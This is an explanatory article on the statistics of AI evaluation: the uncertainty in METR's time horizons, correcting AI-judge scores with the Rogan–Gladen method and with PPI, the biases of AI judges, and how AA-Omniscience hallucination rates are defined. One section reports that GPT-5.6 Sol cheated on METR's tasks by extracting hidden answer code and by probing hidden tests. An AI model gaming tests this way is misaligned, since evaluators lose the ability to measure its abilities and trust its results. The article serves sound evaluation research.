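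Adding long tasks helps reduce the uncertainty. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced the previous set of 170 tasks, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new set, Opus 4.5's horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval of 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. For the same model, the upper end fell to 2.3 times the estimated horizon. However, METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the other 26.

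The improvement lasted only until the next models. Cotra, a METR researcher, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 should not be taken literally, because the model had nearly saturated the test. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were as long as Mythos Preview's horizon, and METR gave only a minimum of 16 hours for that model. The interval for Mythos Preview is proportionally narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, but this doesn't make it more trustworthy. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on these tasks.

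### How much the modelling choices matter

The interval assumes that the curve has the right shape and that the human times are exact. In March 2026 METR tested these assumptions after correcting a mistake of its own. Its software had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The tests then varied other parts of the method. Opus 4.6 was especially sensitive, because it was closest to the limit of the tasks:

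| Change to the method | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as passed | about 9 h |
| Same slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusting for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusting for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

The second row improves the model's results but lowers its 50% horizon because of how the logistic curve is fitted. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a single failure there counts heavily against it. If the predicted chance of success is 99.9%, the penalty for a failure is about 7,000 times the penalty for a success. The best-fitting curve is therefore shallower and falls to 50% at a longer task length. A few failures on easy tasks can add hours to a model's 50% horizon in this way. Without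 those failures, the curve is steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubles to more than two hours.

Using one slope for all models limits this effect. METR compared the methods by fitting each without one family of tasks and checking how well it predicted the results on that family. The shared slope did best. Nguyen and Fithian repeated this kind of comparison and found that the shared slope beat METR's standard method on all but one of 12 measures. These results are a good reason to prefer the estimate of about 8 hours 20 minutes to the published 12 hours.

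About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model might have seen them in training. Leaving them out usually changes a model's 50% horizon by 5 to 10%, but it reduced Opus 4.6's by 40%. Most of that reduction came from a few machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had passed 0 to 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 passed 86 to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. Opus 4.6 is most likely good at this type of task. Even so, a handful of the 228 tasks accounted for almost five hours of its horizon.

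The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates within a factor of 4. The tasks that appear longest are likely to be those whose lengths METR has overestimated, just as the highest-scoring of 27 model variants is likely to have been lucky. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate by how much, METR added more noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, which is very uncertain. When METR added as much noise as the data probably already contain, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose by 150%. In a simpler test, METR capped all human times at eight hours, which lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

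METR concludes that reasonable choices generally keep the result within the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and that the choice of tasks is still the largest source of uncertainty. The first conclusion holds when the changes are made one at a time. Combining private tasks with the adjustment for noise puts the result at the very bottom of the interval, and using either of two alternative curves as well puts it slightly lower still. Most of the changes METR tried lower the horizon, so their effects don't cancel out.

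Another choice has the opposite effect and lowers horizons. METR ignores human attempts that failed, although someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis published in November, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. METR leaves them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. Neither the published 12 hours nor any of the alternatives is clearly the right figure for Opus 4.6, so a careful reader would say only that its horizon on these tasks was probably between several hours and a few days of human work.

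### An uncertain level and a steadier trend

METR's main claim has always been about how fast horizons grow. To estimate this, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date. The *doubling time* is how long the fitted horizon takes to double.

Many errors in the length of models' time horizons don't affect the doubling time. If every human time were 25% longer, every model's horizon would be 25% longer too. On a logarithmic scale, this moves all the points up by the same distance, so the slope of the line, which determines the doubling time, doesn't change. Only errors that affect early and late models differently can change the slope.

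The reanalysis by ErnestScribbler supports this. It treated the human times as uncertain, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If horizons double every four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 in the level is equivalent to a dating error of about five months, which matters little in a trend covering several years.

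The trend could still be biased if the errors grew with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger engineers. If METR did, the long tasks look shorter than they are, recent horizons are too low and growth is faster than it appears. Most long tasks also lack human times, which could similarly distort the estimated acceleration in 2025.

The choice of tasks affects the trend too. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time changed as follows:

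| Period | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days (using the old results for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the trend line became steeper. METR describes its new estimate of progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid. More exactly, the doubling time is 21% shorter, which gives 26% more doublings per year. Anyone who quotes a doubling time should also name the period it covers, since the same data give 89 days for one period and 196 days for another.

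Nguyen and Fithian show that some doublings of the time horizon are harder to achieve than others, although a straight line on a logarithmic scale suggests that they are equal steps. They analysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relation between human time and difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than shorter ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method made better predictions on held-out tasks and substantially changed the horizons of six models that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincided.

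Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. A general measure of ability from their own analysis, once rescaled, matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. But they doubt whether the relation between time and difficulty will stay roughly straight for tasks longer than a day. If longer tasks turn out to be no harder for models than day-long ones, horizons could jump without much improvement in ability. Horizons could also stall while models continue to improve, if difficulty rises steeply with task length.

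METR's data support the past trend better than they support forecasts from it. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four plausible growth curves to the data. The curves fit the past equally well but gave very different forecasts, so the data can't show whether growth will continue at its present rate, speed up or slow down.

Other critics question whether the horizons apply to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations based on METR's chart with records of how AI is used inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated 80% horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the figure for OpenAI's internal work, so the internal figure was about 12 minutes. Naam got the 26.7 hours by converting scores on another index into METR's units, so the comparison doesn't test METR's measurements.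 The two figures also cover different sets of tasks. People at work often give vague instructions or ask for things that can't be done, and if a fifth of all requests fail for such reasons, a model can't reach 80% at any length. Still, the gap is a strong argument against applying METR's horizons to office work without further evidence, which METR itself has warned against.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: when the model cheats

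The disputes above concern how to analyse the attempts, but when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the problem was which attempts to count. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests checked.

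METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 h | 5 h to 40 h |
| Removed | 71 h | 13 h to 11,400 h |
| Counted as successes | over 270 h | not given |

At 167 working hours a month, 11,400 hours is nearly six years of work, estimated from tasks that take at most 30 hours.

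Removing the disputed attempts changes what the pass rate measures. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a long task, solves it honestly in three, fails honestly in one and cheats in six. Its pass rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 90% if it counts as success. Without the six disputed attempts, the pass rate is three out of four, or 75%, but this covers only the attempts in which the agent didn't cheat. If it cheats mainly when it can't find an honest solution, it would have failed most of the removed attempts, and 75% greatly overstates how often it can solve the task honestly.

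If cheating attempts are removed, a model's own behaviour determines which attempts remain. Each model would then be measured on a different selection of tasks, and the models' horizons would no longer be comparable. Leaving out SWE-bench Verified tasks that didn't run properly on a laboratory's machines is different, because those faults would affect any model and don't reflect a particular model's ability. For GPT-5.6 Sol, removing the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most useful for locating its horizon.

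The other two treatments have clearer meanings. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes the task within the rules, which is what most users want to know. It may understate what the model could do if it tried to solve every task honestly, which matters to someone assessing the risks of its abilities. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets the checking program to accept its work by any means. The two pass rates are lower and upper bounds on the model's honest ability, like the bounds for missing tasks on SWE-bench Verified. In the example, the agent would have passed between 30% and 90% of its attempts if it had been unable to cheat.

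METR endorsed none of the three horizons as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The result depended too heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating attempts. Its reviewers could have missed some cheating, and any attempt they missed counted as a success even under the strictest rule. METR also believes that task wording and scaffold prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might have changed the 11.3-hour horizon. The two larger estimates also lie far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

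METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research, and that it would not make fully automated AI research possible. This is a reasonable way to reach a practical conclusion, but the horizon contributed little to the assessment. A short report could say: "The 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The test can't measure this model reliably."

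### The harder tasks of November 2026

METR updated its tests in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations of public models on skills that matter for speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it expects to take humans far longer than the original ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

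Horizons measured on the new tasks can't be compared directly with earlier ones, such as the figure of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. When METR last changed its tasks, the horizons of individual models moved by as much as 57%, even though METR kept most of the old tasks. In METR's experience, an interval usually extends by a factor of about two in each direction when the test has enough long tasks. An estimate of 24 hours would then have an interval of roughly 12 to 48 hours, which makes small differences between the leading models meaningless.

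A doubling time also needs an interval. On the January 2026 tasks, METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 107 to 161 days. Horizons that double every 161 days become about 5 times as long in a year, while those that double every 107 days become almost 11 times as long. News reports have not always distinguished between METR's trends. The original plot, published in March 2025, showed a doubling about every seven months. Newsroom America says that it showed a doubling every four months, but that was the trend since 2023 on the January 2026 tasks.

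METR also included work that requires more judgment, and models did worse on it. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at grading philosophical arguments. A program can't check such work, so people have to decide what counts as a success before anyone can calculate a pass rate or a horizon.

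## Scores given by an AI judge

People can mark answers that no program can, but they are slow and expensive. Many evaluators therefore use a second language model, an AI judge, to read each output and decide whether it is good. If the judge accepts 700 of 1,000 outputs, the evaluators usually report a score of 70%. But readers normally want to know the share that is actually good, meaning the share a careful human would accept, and this can differ a lot from the share the judge accepts.

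### From accepted outputs to good ones

Let θ be the true share of good outputs and p the judge's pass rate. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of good outputs it accepts, and its *specificity* is the share of bad outputs it rejects. The accepted outputs are the good ones it recognised plus the bad ones it let through:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

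This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, it becomes θ = (p − 0.10) / 0.70. Out of 1,000 outputs:

| Judge's pass rate | Good outputs accepted | Bad outputs accepted | Corrected share of good outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
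| 70% | 686 | 14 | 86% |
| 33% | 267 | 67 | 33% |
| 15% | 57 | 93 | 7% |

The direction of the bias depends on how many outputs are good. When most are good, the judge's main mistake is rejecting good ones, so the raw score is too low. When most are bad, its main mistake is accepting bad ones, so the raw score is too high. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) found that false alarms dominate the error for rare categories. For this judge, the raw score is right only when a third of the outputs are good. The judge also compresses the scale, so a model with no good outputs scores 10%, a perfect model scores 80%, and a real improvement of 10 points raises the score by only 7.

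A raw score outside the range of 10% to 80% corrects to an impossible value, such as a negative share of good outputs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points made by different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. With a specificity of 91/94, the judge would call about 3.2% of pairs similar even if none were, so the study set the corrected share to zero whenever the raw share fell below that. The correction also can't recover the number of defects when the judge flags none. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge that detected about a fifth of defects flagged nothing in one batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

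### What the correction costs

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called *Youden's J*. Dividing by J enlarges the random error along with the score. For 1,000 outputs, the raw score of 70% has a 95% interval of ±2.8 points, and dividing by a J of 0.70 widens it to ±4.1 points.

Even that is too narrow, because nobody knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly. Evaluators estimate them from a *calibration set*, a sample of outputs that both people and the judge have labeled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an interval that includes this extra error. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, it rests on

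SE² = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J²,

where q₁ is the sensitivity, q₀ the specificity, n the number of outputs that only the judge has labeled, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of good and bad outputs in the calibration set. With 100 good and 100 bad outputs, the interval around the corrected 86% is ±10.5 points. Most of this comes from the last term. Since most of the model's outputs are good, an error in the sensitivity matters far more than an error in the specificity.

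The evaluator should therefore spend more of the human labels on good outputs. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for accurate judges:

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √( (1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁) ).

Here the rule splits the same 200 labels into 154 good outputs and 46 bad ones, which narrows the interval to ±8.9 points. The rule needs rough values for q₀ and q₁, so the paper suggests starting with a pilot of about ten outputs of each kind.

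When the judge is weak, the corrected score is too imprecise to be useful. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60, J is 0.20. For a model with 50% good outputs, 1,000 verdicts and a calibration set of 100 good and 100 bad outputs would then give an interval of ±37 points. If a judge accepts good and bad outputs equally often, J is zero and the pass rate contains no information about quality.

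Lee and colleagues tested their corrected interval on simulated data, with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7, 1,000 test outputs and 200 calibration outputs. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few accuracies where the bias was small. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time at all 21 accuracies they tried. They also used GPT-4.1-mini to judge real contests from Chatbot Arena, with a tenth of the human votes for calibration. Coverage was 95% to 99% for the six models, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

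An evaluator with 200 human labels could also estimate the score from those labels alone. In the running example, human labels on 200 randomly chosen outputs would estimate the 86% to within ±4.8 points, about half the error of the corrected judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge does better, assuming that it can label an unlimited number of outputs. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. If both are 90%, the judge helps only when the true share of good outputs is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, where judging is easier.

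### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses human labels only to measure the judge's mistakes. If people have labeled a random sample of the model's outputs, those labels are also direct evidence about the model. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) makes use of both. Its basic form is

estimate = judge's pass rate on the unlabeled outputs + average of (human label − judge's label) on the labeled outputs.

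Suppose that people accept 171 of 200 sampled outputs and the judge accepts 140 of the same 200. The judge is 15.5 points too harsh, so a pass rate of 70% on the other outputs becomes 85.5%. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and adjusts them:

estimate = human pass rate on the labeled outputs + λ × (judge's pass rate on the unlabeled outputs − judge's pass rate on the labeled outputs).

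The analyst chooses λ to make the variance as small as possible. With λ = 0 the judge has no influence. A poor judge gets a λ near zero, and the result falls back on the human labels instead of becoming wildly uncertain. In the example the best λ is 0.34, and the methods compare as follows:

| Method, with 200 random human labels | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, plus 1,000 judge verdicts | ±8.7 points |
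| PPI, plus 1,000 judge verdicts | ±6.2 points |
| PPI++, plus 1,000 judge verdicts | ±4.2 points |

The order of the last three rows holds generally. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be for pass-or-fail labels. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes from contests between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 10% of the votes as human labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. An interval of 96 points covers almost every possible win rate. But the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given intervals of about 24 to 26 points, so using these judges, whose J ranged from 0.14 to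 0.46, did not reduce the number of human labels needed.

Arawjo gives a formula for how much a judge helps. If people label m of N outputs, and ρ is the correlation between human and judge labels, PPI++ is worth

m / ( 1 − ρ² (1 − m/N) )

human labels. For the judge in the example ρ² is 0.29, so 200 labels do the work of about 262. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which is worth roughly 1.5 times as many labels, and giving up on the judge below 0.2. The value depends on the outputs as well as the judge. If half the outputs were good, the same judge would have a ρ² of 0.49. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, and treats 15 as the minimum.

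PPI works only if the labeled outputs are a random sample of those under test. Suppose the evaluator reuses the calibration set of 100 good and 100 bad outputs. People accept 50% of it and the judge accepts 45%, so PPI adds 5 points to the raw 70% to get 75%, when the truth is 86%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is still right, because its correction depends only on the judge's error rates on good and bad outputs. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. PPI++ is the better choice when people can label a fresh random sample. When they can't, Rogan–Gladen makes sense, provided that the judge's error rates are the same on the calibration set as on the outputs under test.

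An evaluator with a fresh sample could write: "The judge accepted 70% of 1,000 outputs. Based on human labels for 200 other outputs chosen at random, we estimate that people would accept 86% (95% interval 81% to 90%)."

### One calibration set for two models

If a judge's error rates were the same for every model, an evaluator could measure them once and use them for all later models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go wrong. When models A and B share a calibration set, the specificity cancels out of the comparison:

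corrected lead of A = (A's raw pass rate − B's raw pass rate) / J.

The correction therefore just enlarges the raw gap. If the judge favours the wrong model, the corrected result favours it more strongly.

Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. A judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. Fiedler could check every method against the answer key, and used a third of the questions for calibration. In the shared version, the calibration labels came only from Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were a company's current model and Gemma 3 a possible replacement.

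On mathematics the two models were practically tied. With Mistral Large as the judge, the results were:

| Method | Gemma 3's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +0.3 points | |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 points | −7.8 to −1.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −8.9 points | −15.6 to −3.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | −3.7 points | −17.6 to +8.1 |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | −0.9 points | −8.4 to +5.9 |

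Anyone who used the shared correction would have wrongly declared Qwen the clear winner. For the PPI++ result in the last row, Fiedler used the same number of labels as for the shared correction, but split them between the two models. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same false winner, with a corrected lead of −5.7 points.

The cause was a modest difference in how the judge graded the two models. Mistral Large accepted 95% of Qwen's correct answers but only 89% of Gemma 3's, and was also slightly worse at spotting Gemma 3's mistakes. Its J was 0.52 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma 3. The interval for the difference in J included zero, so a routine check would not have ruled out using one calibration for both models. But an interval that includes zero doesn't show that two quantities are equal, and when two models are nearly tied, even a small difference in the judge's accuracy can make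 one appear better.

On biology, Mistral Large's J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma 3, a clear warning that it could barely tell Gemma 3's good answers from its bad ones. Gemma 3's true lead was 4.8 points, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind. Changing the formula isn't enough when a judge is this poor. PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 excluded the true lead.

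Fiedler's checklist for reports has seven points:

1. Say whether the score is raw or corrected, and by which method.
2. Treat the score of one model and the comparison of two as separate problems.
3. Give the size of the calibration set and say whether the models share it.
4. Give confidence intervals and say which sources of error they include.
5. Report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals.
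6. For a comparison, report the difference in J between the models, with its interval.
7. If these figures look bad, weaken the claim.

The last point is needed because an evaluator who follows the others may try several corrections and be tempted to pick the one that gives the result they like best.

### Ratings from 1 to 10

Many judges give a rating instead of a verdict, and evaluators report the average. A rating scale is *ordinal*, meaning that a 9 is better than an 8, but the step from 8 to 9 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. Suppose model A gets a 7 for every answer, while model B gets a 9 for half its answers and a 4 for the rest. A leads by 7 to 6.5. But if users find a 7 only slightly more useful than a 4, so that ratings of 4, 7 and 9 are worth 4, 5 and 9 to them, B leads by 6.5 to 5, even though the order of the ratings hasn't changed. A safer summary is the share of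 answers that reach a stated rating, such as 8 or more. This is a pass rate, so the methods above can correct it.

Correcting the whole distribution of ratings takes many more labels, because the evaluator has to estimate how often the judge gives each rating to answers of each true rating. On a ten-point scale, that means 90 separate probabilities. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that rated conference papers on a six-point scale and avoided extreme ratings. Of 1,000 papers, 250 deserved a "weak accept", the judge gave that rating to about 312, and the correction brought the estimate down to about 265. If only the average matters, PPI is simpler, because it adjusts the judge's average by the mean gap between human and judge ratings. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges agreed most closely with people on a scale from 0 to 5.

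An AI judge can also give the same answer different scores each time it rates it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges rated the same answers to 29 questions 50 times each, and 44.7% of the variance in the ratings came from the judges' own randomness. A single 8 against a single 9 is therefore poor evidence that one answer is better. Averaging ten ratings per answer would reduce the random part to about 7% of the variance. *The Coin Flip Judge?* attributes the remaining variance to real differences in quality, but some of it could come from consistent bias, which looks the same in repeated ratings.

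Repetition can't remove that bias. A judge that always prefers the first of two answers would agree with itself perfectly, and *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes real judges with very high self-agreement and severe bias of this kind. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000, three or more times each. The harshest and the most lenient judge differed by 219 points on average, although all 12 had similar correlations with human scores (0.47 to 0.56). Correlation only measures whether a judge puts essays in the right order, so it doesn't detect a judge that is equally harsh on every essay. Averaging repeated scores made them more stable but no more accurate.

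New versions of a judge can also shift the scores. All five version changes that Sunkavalli examined did so, by up to 133 points, so a school could see its students' marks fall sharply because a company updated its model. Calibrating with 30 to 100 human-scored essays was enough to remove most of the error that calibration can remove.

Averaging the ratings of several judges helps only partly, because it cancels the mistakes that differ between judges but keeps the ones they share. Arawjo had six models from six providers rate 860 student essays on four topics, and averaged their ratings. Agreement with human raters was "substantial" by the usual standard (a weighted kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, the averaged ratings showed a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), while trained human raters' scores for all 860 essays did not (p = 0.47). PPI with 30 human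 labels per topic also found no significant difference (p = 0.31).

In Arawjo's simulations of rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement between judge and humans was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers usually consider high enough to trust the judge. This is probably because a small consistent bias is easier to detect when the judge has little random error, so the bias produces a statistically significant result that researchers can mistake for a real effect.

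### Length and a judge's own style

Early studies found that AI judges preferred longer answers, but judges now differ. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded answers with extra text and measured each judge's preference for the padded versions, with zero meaning no preference. Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Llama preferred the padded answers (+0.24 to +0.44), Claude preferred the shorter ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). An evaluator therefore can't correct for length without first testing the judge being used. A model trained to write concisely could lose points with one judge and gain them with another, even if the substance of its answers stayed the same.

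Some older biases have weakened. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that language-model judges from 2026 hardly ever change their verdict when the two answers swap places. They also tested a cheaper kind of judge that returns only a probability for each option. The order of the answers affected all eight of these models, and rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical one's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

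A judge's preference for its own answers is harder to measure. If a judge ranks its own answers first, they may be the best, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that simple comparisons can mix preference with quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight judges favoured their own answers in this way, including those whose answers the others ranked low.

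This result rules out quality as the explanation, but it doesn't show that the judges recognise their own work. A model that has learned a mistaken medical claim may both write it and accept it when judging. Revealing the authors' names made the preference slightly weaker, which also suggests that recognition isn't the main cause. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task in which models made selections instead of writing text, so writing style couldn't affect the scores. The preference disappeared when the judges didn't know whose selections they were scoring. But labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, whoever had made it, and labelling it as another's lowered it. Hiding authorship is therefore sensible, but it won't remove a preference that comes from the text itself.

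A judge that favours its own answers is another case of error rates that differ between models. It accepts more of its own answers, both good and bad, than of a rival's, so a shared calibration set can't correct the comparison. Choosing a judge unrelated to either model avoids the most obvious conflict but doesn't guarantee equal treatment. In Fiedler's test, Mistral Large underrated Gemma 3 relative to Qwen, although it was unrelated to both. So did Gemma 4, which is from the same family as Gemma 3. Only human labels for each model's outputs revealed the difference.

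## Rates counted over part of the data: AI hallucination

A rate can mislead readers who mistake which answers it covers, even when every answer was graded correctly. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" for each model, which is meant to show how often the model gives a false answer instead of declining to answer. In November 2026 the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%. The denominator leaves out every question that the model answered correctly, so the rate doesn't mean that 59% of its answers were false.

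### How the test counts answers

The rate comes from a test of factual knowledge introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and they are meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. Each question has one short answer, such as a name or a date. The models can't use search or other tools, and the prompt says that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

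An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. With c, p, i and a as the numbers of responses in these four groups,

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

A partially correct answer is accurate but has the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8. If a model says it doesn't know but names two possibilities, the judge should grade the response as not attempted. A model can therefore lower its hallucination rate by hedging its guesses.

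The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declines every question scores 0. Such a model would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 paper, because only three scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. Jackson and colleagues ran each model through the questions once, since ten repeated runs of a few models gave almost the same index. Those repeated runs don't measure the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which is about 2 points in either direction for Claude 4.1 Opus.

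In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. The rates below come from its posts *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and from its results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
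|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The setting matters, since Gemini 4 Carbon's rate at high effort is nearly three times its rate at medium effort. But the table doesn't show which model is the most reliable source of facts. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest index, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%, both at maximum effort. The difference between the two, about 12%, is the share of questions it answered wrongly. Dividing that by the 21% it didn't answer correctly gives a hallucination rate of about 57%, nearly as high as GPT-6.2 Astra's. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the lowest rates, 8%.

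### Two models and 100 questions

Suppose model A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 24 wrongly, and declines 16. Model B answers 20 correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines 60. Neither gives a partially correct answer.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60/100 = 60% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong answers among questions not answered correctly) | 24/40 = 60% | 20/80 = 25% |
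| Wrong answers among answers given | 24/84 = 29% | 20/40 = 50% |
| Wrong answers among all questions | 24/100 = 24% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Omniscience Index | 36 | 0 |

Half of the answers B gives are wrong, compared with less than a third of A's, even though the hallucination rate makes B look much more trustworthy.

The same thing happened with real models in 2025. GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. GPT-5 was therefore wrong on 49% of all questions (0.81 × 61%) and Haiku on 22% (0.26 × 84%). Leaving aside partially correct answers, 56% of GPT-5's answers were wrong, and 58% of Haiku's. Haiku gave far fewer wrong answers because it answered far fewer questions, but its answers were no more reliable than GPT-5's.

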